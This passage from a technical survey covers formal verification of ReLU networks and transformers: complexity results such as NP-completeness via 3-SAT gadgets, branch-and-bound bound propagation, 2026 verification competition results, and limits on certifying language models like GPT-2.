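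A second network had 38 ReLUs and therefore about 275 billion possible patterns. Finding the feasible ones took 15 hours, and checking a property on them took another 5 minutes and 25 seconds. The SMT solver MathSAT checked the same property directly in 43 minutes, while the solver Z3 took more than five days.

For a single property, MathSAT is the better choice, but the list of feasible paths can be reused for other properties of the same network. If each further property took about as long as the first, the time saved would make up for the 15 hours after 24 properties. Reusing the list means storing it, so memory grows with the number of feasible patterns. A verifier that discards each region after checking it saves this memory but must repeat the enumeration for the next property.

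### Measurements on the same network

Direct comparisons of explicit and symbolic checking on neural networks are scarce. The closest is Jia and Rinard's test of their rounding method against ReluVal, a verifier that computes bounds and splits the input range. They used the "strong left" property of ACAS Xu and networks of two sizes:

| Method | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
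| ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Listing all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Listing the 60 points the property covers | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, while listing the full grid took 2.3 times as long. Listing runs the network once per input, however complicated its activation patterns are. ReluVal ran on several processor cores, and the listing ran on one.

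However, the two methods solved different problems. ReluVal covered every real-valued input in the permitted range, whereas 60 points are enough only for a network with a rounding layer in front. The comparison also covers only running time, so it does not test the claim about memory.

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) chose a symbolic tool without measuring the alternatives. They wanted to know how much noise a small leukaemia classifier, with 6 input nodes, 20 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, could tolerate. They expected the number of states to grow exponentially with the noise and considered diagram-based checkers too limited by memory, so they used nuXmv, a model checker that can work with an SMT solver. With it, they showed that noise of up to 11 percent, in whole-percent steps, never changed the network's answer for any test sample it had classified correctly.

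Checking every noise combination individually would also have worked here. Each of the six inputs has 23 possible noise levels, from −11 to +11 percent, which gives 23^6, or about 148 million, combinations. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network, checking them all would take about a minute per sample and use almost no memory.

Naseer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their choice. They describe diagram-based model checkers as limited by space because of their "PSPACE-complete computational complexity", and SAT-based ones as NP-complete. But these terms classify problems, not data structures. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a program can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes.

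Biere and colleagues compare two different problems, unbounded and bounded checking of properties in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states. The unbounded problem is PSPACE-complete with any tool. The bounded problem is in NP because it only requires deciding whether a counterexample with at most k steps exists. A tool based on decision diagrams could solve this easier problem too. For a feed-forward network with ReLUs, finding a violation is NP-complete, whether the verifier uses decision diagrams or clauses.

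By definition, every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial memory, so PSPACE-completeness would not explain the memory failures. Diagrams can exceed that amount because they store whole sets of states, while algorithms that stay within it may have to recompute the same states repeatedly.

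## Why the worst case stays exponential

Every complete method described so far runs out of time or memory on some queries, whether it represents the network as a diagram, clauses or linear constraints. The reason is that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A verifier that settled every query quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

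### What NP-completeness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP requires only that a program can check a proof of a "yes" in that time. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one per pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

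A reduction is a polynomial-time translation from one problem to another that preserves the answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether a formula in conjunctive normal form with three literals per clause has a solution. Since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, a reduction from 3-SAT to network verification proves that verification is NP-hard. Any fast verifier could then be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

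### Building a network from a formula

The reduction represents true as 1 and false as 0, and assembles the network from small parts called gadgets. A variable x keeps its value, and its negation is 1 − x. For clauses, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, use the gadget

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1),

where s is the number of true literals in the clause:

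| s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | Clause gadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gadget outputs 1 exactly when the clause is true. To join m clauses with "and", the network computes ReLU(c1 + … + cm − (m − 1)), where c1 to cm are the clause outputs. The result is 1 if all of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) illustrates the reduction with the formula

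(x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) and (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3) and (¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4).

For the input 1000, each clause has one true literal, so the network outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. For 1010, the second clause has no true literal, so the output is ReLU(2 − 2) = 0.

The remaining problem is that the network accepts any real input. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, so each clause has s = 3/2 and its gadget outputs 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. This input would "satisfy" every formula, even one with no solution. Restricting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 does not help, because linear inequalities that allow 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

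The last gadget solves this. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, attach the following to each input:

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

This equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The verification problem is to find an input that makes the formula's output 1 and all these gadgets 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. With n variables and m clauses, the network has 2n + 2m + 1 ReLUs, or 15 in the example, so writing it down takes polynomial time.

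The hardness proof that Katz and colleagues published with Reluplex in 2017 had a mistake at this point. Their gadget was ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small constant ε, and they claimed that its output is at most ε only if x is close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that the output is at most ε for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2 it is 0, so the all-halves input passes the test. The theorem is still correct, and the new gadget repairs the proof.

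Sälzer and Lange also show that very simple networks are already hard. With inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer and one output are enough:

y = (sum over all variables of |x − 1/2|) − (sum over all clauses of ReLU(1 − s)).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the example needs 11. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every clause is true. The query is therefore whether y can equal n/2, which is 2 in the example. The input 1000 gives y = 2, 1010 gives y = 1, and setting every input to 1/2 gives y = 0. The problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number.

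### Why verification belongs to NP

The other half of the theorem requires every "yes" to have a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU, rather than a counterexample, whose real numbers can have infinitely many digits. Katz and colleagues did not show that a short counterexample always exists. Fixing the pattern leaves only linear constraints, as in the SMT encoding, so a program can check the pattern by solving one linear program in polynomial time.

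For the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a verifier might check whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. If the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, the constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = x and y ≥ 0.5, and the linear program has a solution such as x = 0.5. The argument also fills the gap in the 2017 proof. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one with polynomially many digits, so a short counterexample exists.

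A real verifier has to find the right activation pattern itself, and k ReLUs have up to 2^k patterns. If k is bounded by a constant, so is the number of patterns, and verification takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has. With 20 ReLUs, for instance, the verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs.

If a property is violated, the violation always has a short proof. But because deciding whether a property is violated is NP-complete, some properties that hold have no short proof in any format unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Certificates for those properties would be long even if a solver found them instantly.

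### Quantised networks

Alsmann and colleagues prove that having only finitely many inputs does not make a quantised network easier to verify. The reduction still works because its weights and biases are simple numbers such as 1/2 and 1, which any reasonable number format represents exactly. The format only needs enough bits to add up the clauses, and 9 bits before the binary point are enough for 500 clauses. Membership in NP is even easier to show than for real numbers, because a counterexample has a fixed number of bits per input and a program can check it by running the network.

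They compare two ways to write the property. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities. A bit-vector specification can also refer to single bits, for example to require that an output's last bit is 0. This allows 2 and 4 but not 3, which no list of linear inequalities can do. They also distinguish a network that already uses a fixed number format from a query that contains an exact network and, separately, the format in which to run it:

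| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not covered |
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate bit width, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate bit width, floating-point with fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate bit width, any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

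PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE and at least as hard as anything in NP. NEXPTIME is an even larger class, where checking a proof may take exponential time.

Specifying the bit width separately matters because a short query can then require very long numbers. In binary, 31 digits are enough to specify a width of 2^30 bits, or about a billion. A counterexample made of such numbers is far longer than the query, so checking it no longer takes time polynomial in the query's length.

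Henzinger and colleagues proved PSPACE-hardness by using these long numbers to encode Boolean formulas with "for every" and "there exists". One such formula is "for every x there exists a y that differs from x". Each bit position represents one case, here one value of x, so two bits suffice. The network outputs the constant 01 for x, which lists both possible values, and y is a free two-bit number. The specification requires x and y to differ in every bit. y = 10 satisfies this, so the formula is true. With 30 "for every" variables, the numbers need 2^30 bits.

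Alsmann and colleagues say this result is often misunderstood. It is a lower bound, so it shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard but not that it is PSPACE-complete. It also uses bit-vector specifications, while the NP-completeness theorem for real-valued networks uses linear ones, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of quantisation. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the richer specifications. Henzinger and colleagues had attributed it to the quantised networks, because deciding whether a bit-vector formula of this kind has a solution is on its own in NP.

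In the table, the problem moves from NP-complete to PSPACE only when the specification uses bit-vector operations and the bit width is given separately, so neither explanation fits the results completely. The problem stays NP-complete if the network is already quantised or the specification is linear. The move to PSPACE also requires the network, because its additions carry information from one bit position to the next, while the specification's bitwise operations treat each position separately. An 8-bit network already installed on its hardware falls under the NP-complete case.

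To prove the matching upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues process the numbers one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. The procedure stores only its position, the carries, some rounding information and the activation pattern, which fit into polynomial memory even if the numbers are exponentially long. Floating-point addition makes this harder because it first shifts one number to line it up with the other. If the exponents can be arbitrarily long, so can the shift, and the procedure may have to store too many bits. A fixed exponent width limits the shift. It remains open whether general floating-point verification is also in PSPACE.

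### Polynomial, exponential and in between

Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can always finish in polynomial time, whatever encoding it uses. If building the diagram or formula is fast, solving it must be slow for some networks. On 3 December 2026, Computational Complexity described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The lower bound for decision diagrams of multiplication does not depend on whether P = NP.

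NP-completeness alone does not imply that a problem requires exponential time, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Researchers used to rely on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, also found by an AI model. The notation o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

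According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's SAT algorithm is on the order of n·log log n/√(log n). The running time is still far from polynomial, and the saving over exhaustive search grows extremely slowly with n. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula, so the result does not make SAT-based verification faster.

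The algorithm does not give a subexponential method for ReLU networks in general either. According to the blog post, it brings nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given target. The best known algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. The gadget that forces an input to be 0 or 1 turns Subset Sum into a verification query. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the query asks whether 3·x1 + 5·x2 + 8·x3 can equal 11 when every input is 0 or 1. This takes one hidden layer with two ReLUs per number, since x = ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x) + 1/2. A verifier whose running time was subexponential in the number of ReLUs would therefore beat the best known algorithms for Subset Sum.

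### A benchmark made from 3-SAT formulas

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark, SAT ReLU, whose networks are built by this kind of reduction. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a test for bugs in verifiers, because the correct answers are known in advance. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, for a maximum of 700. The competition's rules limited each benchmark to six hours in total, an average of 3.6 minutes per formula.

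| Tool | Solutions found (of 50) | Proofs that none exists (of 50) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |

Four tools solved every problem. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns how running time grows, because 100 variables are few. The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty, since SAT solvers solved most of Narodytska and colleagues' formulas for binarized networks, which had over a million variables on average.

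The performance of NNV and n2v depends heavily on the structure of the network. Neither tool proved any SAT ReLU formula unsatisfiable, yet both proved all 45 true properties of networks that predict the remaining lifetime of aircraft components, and n2v proved all 64 true properties in a benchmark on distorted digits. One likely reason is that the inputs in SAT ReLU range from 0 to 1, so simple bounds leave every ReLU undecided. In a local robustness query, the inputs vary much less, and bounds often settle most ReLUs before the search begins.

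Trained networks can also be hard to verify. Jia and Rinard's solver timed out on most queries about a large binarized digit classifier they had trained without a penalty on high thresholds.

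## How large a network can be verified

The practical limit on network size has to come from experiments, because the NP-completeness theorem sets no size limit for any particular network. The broadest experimental evidence comes from the annual verification competition, where the best tools combine bound propagation with a search procedure called branch and bound.

### Computing bounds and splitting cases

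Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original query. The verifier takes a case from the list and computes bounds on the network's output. If the bounds prove the property for that case, it discards the case. Otherwise it splits the case in two, usually by making an undecided ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other, and puts both halves on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds. Most tools also look for counterexamples directly, since a single one ends the search.

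Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the following neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

The output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a series of increasingly precise methods, which give these results here:

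1. *Intervals.* Since h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at least 0, y is at most 1.
2. *Linear bounds (CROWN).* Each undecided ReLU lies between two straight lines. The line above h1 is (x + 1)/2. The line below h2 is α·(x − 0.5), where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 0, y is at most (x + 1)/2, so the upper bound is still 1.
3. *Optimised slopes (α-CROWN).* Gradient steps adjust α to tighten the bound. The best value is 1/4, which gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.
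4. *A split on h1.* If h1 is inactive, x is at most 0, so h2 is inactive too and y is 0. If h1 is active, y equals x − 2·h2, and a slope of 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases satisfy the property.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes the lines of one layer after another until only the inputs remain.

Each split adds a condition, for example that a neuron's weighted sum z is at least 0. Ehlers's solver passes such conditions to a linear program. The β-CROWN method instead adds β·z to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. The result is still a valid upper bound where z ≥ 0, because β·z is never negative there. Its maximum over the input range can be lower, because a positive β reduces the bound at inputs where z < 0. The method chooses β and the slopes together by taking gradient steps.

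This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which are fastest when they apply the same matrix multiplications to a lot of data at once. A linear programming solver solves each case separately, while the library behind α-β-CROWN can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

SMT solvers for ReLU networks and branch and bound both split the problem into cases and use bounds to prune them. The main difference is that NeuralSAT also learns clauses from failed cases, whereas plain branch and bound only discards them. That difference is shrinking, because BICCOS, an extension of α-β-CROWN, derives additional constraints from the search tree and uses them to tighten the bounds.

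A verifier that stops after the third step is fast and sound but incomplete. In the example, it would answer "unknown" although the property holds. Better slopes would not help, because 0.75 is the lowest bound possible when each neuron has its own lines. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A joint bound on both neurons, here h1 − 2·h2 ≤ 0.5, gives a tighter bound without a split. Computing joint bounds for every group of neurons takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few neurons that a splitting heuristic rates as important. With this addition, Marabou solved 49 percent more robustness queries on networks for handwritten digits.

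### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

α-β-CROWN has won the competition every year since 2021. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that placed ninth:

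| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect, or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α-β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94 percent. This is not an estimate of how many real-world queries a verifier can settle, since the teams themselves proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which ones to include in the regular track.

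SuperSimple's results show how much can be verified from bounds alone, without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. The comparison is slightly unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a GPU and three benchmarks excluded images that simple bounds could already verify. The gap varied widely across benchmarks. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 true properties of malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 for ACAS Xu.

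The penalty column counts both wrong answers and "violated" answers without a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT's 94 penalties may not all be wrong answers. Agate, which came last, has 955 penalties, and its developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's penalties, 86 came from the safeNLP benchmark and the other eight from SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third.

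A tool can also earn points without proving anything. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimising inputs, and can report that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but 204 of them counted as correct. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

Vibecheck's team built the second-placed tool in about two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. It combines known methods, including linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and several geometric representations of sets, with a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck had no penalties and found 39 of the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, compared with 45 for α-β-CROWN. AI agents can evidently now build a verifier close to the state of the art, although the absence of penalties does not prove that Vibecheck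 is sound.

Neither year's ranking included Marabou or any tool based on decision diagrams or a pure SAT encoding, so the rankings provide no direct evidence of how diagrams or SAT encodings would have performed. The closest tool was NeuralSAT, which uses a conflict-driven search over ReLU states. The most relevant benchmark for these methods used binarized networks for traffic signs. Of its 45 properties, α-β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, but no tool proved any. Nobody entered a solver with native constraints for binarized neurons, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

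### Why the number of parameters misleads

The number of parameters, meaning weights and biases, is the usual measure of a network's size, but it is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. These are α-β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
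| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |

Every query about the largest network was solved, but 77 queries about transformers with roughly 1/2,000 as many parameters remained unsolved. The tiny drone network was also hard for most tools. PyRAT, which ranked third overall, proved none of the drone network's 68 true properties.

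The number of parameters mainly determines how long it takes to compute the bounds once. How many times the verifier must compute them depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, which depends on the query. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons on one side of zero. In another benchmark, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α-β-CROWN settled 99 of those 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

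The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided ReLUs by rewriting networks to compute the same functions with more of them. For example, if a weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU is always active and outputs z. The formula ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are undecided. In 2026, α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in this benchmark, which also includes the original networks, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

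Verifiers that split input ranges, as Marabou does for ACAS Xu, can face many more regions when a network has more inputs. Halving every input's range gives four regions for a network with two inputs and 2^3,072 for one with 3,072. The lattice networks have few inputs and many parameters that are zero, which helps to explain why five tools could solve every query about them, even though some have 67 million parameters.

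Training can make verification easier as well. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks, trained six image classifiers specifically to be provably robust and ran α-β-CROWN on 10,000 queries for each. With 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, about 5 percent:

| Images, largest change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Timeouts |
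|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Queries with the largest permitted change timed out least often. The networks had been trained to withstand that change, which probably lowered their accuracy a lot but let bounds settle more of the queries. Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the standard network has the higher proved rate. But if the networks were in fact robust on every query that timed out, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent, so it is not known which is more robust.

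### Memory on graphics processors

Running on a GPU makes memory a constraint again. The GPU that most teams used in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory, which must hold the network's weights, the coefficients of the linear bounds, and the slopes α for every open case in the current batch.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways to divide this load between two GPUs. In *tensor parallelism*, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and computes with only that half. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this reduced peak memory use from 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU to 13.5 on each of two. In deeper networks, the method avoids constant communication between the GPUs by using simple intervals for some inner neurons, which loosens the bounds. On digit classifiers, the bounds shifted by up to 5.6 for a medium-depth network and by up to 792 for a deeper one. They were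 still sound, but those for the deeper network were practically useless.

In the other method, *fully sharded data parallelism*, each GPU also stores half of the weights, but fetches the other half of a layer just before using it and deletes it afterwards. The bounds stay bit-for-bit identical. For wide networks, this method reduced peak memory per GPU by 34 to 39 percent, although the two GPUs together used more memory than one GPU had used alone.

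Neither saving carries over to branch and bound, because the weights take up little of the memory. One digit classifier has 1.5 megabytes of weights, but the slopes for a batch of 4,096 cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs slightly increased peak memory, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per GPU. For a vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters and 0.3 megabytes of weights, peak memory was 1,020 megabytes per GPU.

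Smaller batches reduce the verifier's memory use but increase its running time, because each pass covers fewer cases. With 512 cases in a batch instead of 4,096, the digit classifier needed 212 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes, rather than the weights, between GPUs.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain two operations that are difficult to bound. Attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Many verifiers represent sets of values as geometric shapes called zonotopes. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) reports that ordinary zonotopes cannot capture softmax precisely. A more expressive version can, but existing implementations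 are impractical for large models because they rely on mixed-integer solvers that take exponential time.

The competition's vision transformers are small and simplified, with two or three layers of three attention heads each. They classify about 60 percent of small colour photographs correctly. Each query allows every colour value to change by up to 1/255. α-β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 photographs robust within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest queries, so the rate for ordinary photographs would be higher.

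Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result is doubtful because the designers had also removed photographs with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on two other benchmarks.

For language models, the most ambitious results concern GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies its small version, which has 124 million parameters. The main results are about single attention heads, the parts of a layer that set how much weight each earlier word gets. The paper proves that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same word across a set of slightly changed inputs.

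The test used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer that detect such repetitions. When each number in the words' internal representation could change by 0.0005, one head was proven to keep its focus in all 60 sentences, but the other in only one. Inspecting only the original sentences had not revealed this difference. With changes of 0.002, neither head could be certified for any sentence.

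The researchers estimate that these changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest real word, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word with another.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also report certificates for the whole of GPT-2, which they believe are the first at this size. The certificates rely on an approximation error estimated from random samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 2. The researchers call the results sound and found no counterexamples, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so the certificates are weaker than a proof. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 percent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Random testing and targeted attacks found no violation in 91 percent of cases.

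To understand a language model, researchers often train a simpler network that imitates part of it and whose neurons correspond to readable topics such as "pathogen" or "workplace". In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how much the simpler network's output can differ from that of the part it imitates when words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms.

One method represents each word and its synonyms by the smallest convex region that contains them. Ten words with five options each give almost 10 million sentences, but ten regions cover them all. The regions also contain points that do not correspond to any word, so the method may fail to prove a property that holds for every real sentence.

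For one stand-in near the beginning of GPT-2, the proved limit was typically below 1 for each output number. This guarantee is weak, because the model's own values changed by about as much under the same kind of rewording. In later layers the differences were larger. Retraining a stand-in in the middle of the model with verification in mind cut the proved limit by about 90 percent, but even then only two or three of the 20 topics most active for a sentence provably stayed in the top 20.

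None of these proofs covers the path from the input sentence through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built a separate set of possible values for each layer because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Two other projects have similar aims. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), Chen, Ladner and colleagues propose a framework for certifying fairness when words are replaced with synonyms. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), the NeuralSAT team works towards a representation of value sets suited to large GPT models.

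### Properties that nobody can write down

Even an unlimited verifier needs a precise property to check. The competition's specification language describes a violation as constraints on a network's input and output numbers. Such constraints can easily express the property that the answer stays the same when no colour value changes by more than 1/255. A ban on harmful medical advice is hard to express this way because no agreed formula separates all harmful texts from all harmless ones. Whether advice is harmful depends on its meaning, the reader and the circumstances.

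A second network could judge the first network's outputs. The 2026 version of the specification language supports properties that involve several networks, so a verifier could in principle try to prove that the judge never rejects an output. But the judge's mistakes would carry over into the proof. A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, with each token fed back as input, so a proof about a single step does not cover the whole answer.

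The safeNLP benchmark shows what researchers verify instead. It uses two collections of sentences, one with questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one with medical queries. The designers prepared each query in four steps:

1. Take a sentence of the type that the classifier should recognise.
2. Create variations with the same meaning by changing letters or words, or by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
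3. Convert all variations into lists of 30 numbers with a language model called Sentence-BERT.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these lists, with a lower and an upper limit for each number.

The property to verify is that a small classifier recognises every point in the box. The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLUs and two outputs, with about 4,000 parameters. α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 queries, proving the property in 418 and refuting it in 662.

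A proof guarantees that the classifier will recognise the variations the designers generated and any other sentence whose numbers fall inside the box. It does not cover rephrasings that fall outside the box, and the verifier does not analyse Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier. A refutation is also hard to interpret, since the counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger models. A verified filter could, for example, reliably detect certain medical questions, but it would not guarantee that the larger model answers them safely.

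### Prospects for frontier models

Ladner and Althoff argue that recent progress has made formal verification usable for language models, and they propose verifying an entire model by passing a set of inputs through one layer after another. Some evidence supports this. Their retraining experiment shows that part of a network can become much easier to verify if its developers train it for that purpose. The work on GPT-2 by Zhang, Huang and colleagues avoids a known problem with the layer-by-layer approach, in which the description of the set grows so quickly that the computation stops after one layer. Vibecheck also suggests that building new verifiers will take much less human work.

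Most of the scepticism comes from the same researchers. Ladner and Althoff concede that their plan is still a vision. Shmuel and Katz write that existing methods scale only to a limited extent because the problem is NP-complete. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen describes complete verification as a growing bottleneck even for image classifiers trained to be provably robust. These classifiers have seven layers and are far simpler than a frontier language model.

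On current evidence, the sceptics are right about whole frontier models. The largest model that Ladner and Althoff studied has only about 2 billion parameters. The strict proofs cover single layers or smaller parts, and the certificates for the whole of GPT-2 rely on a sampled estimate. Better verifiers and training methods may well raise these limits, but they will not supply the missing specifications. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's next-word prediction changes in 21 percent of cases when a single word is replaced by a listed synonym. The robustness formula counts every such change as a violation, so even a perfect verifier would report them all, although some may be sensible reactions to a slight change in meaning rather than real errors.
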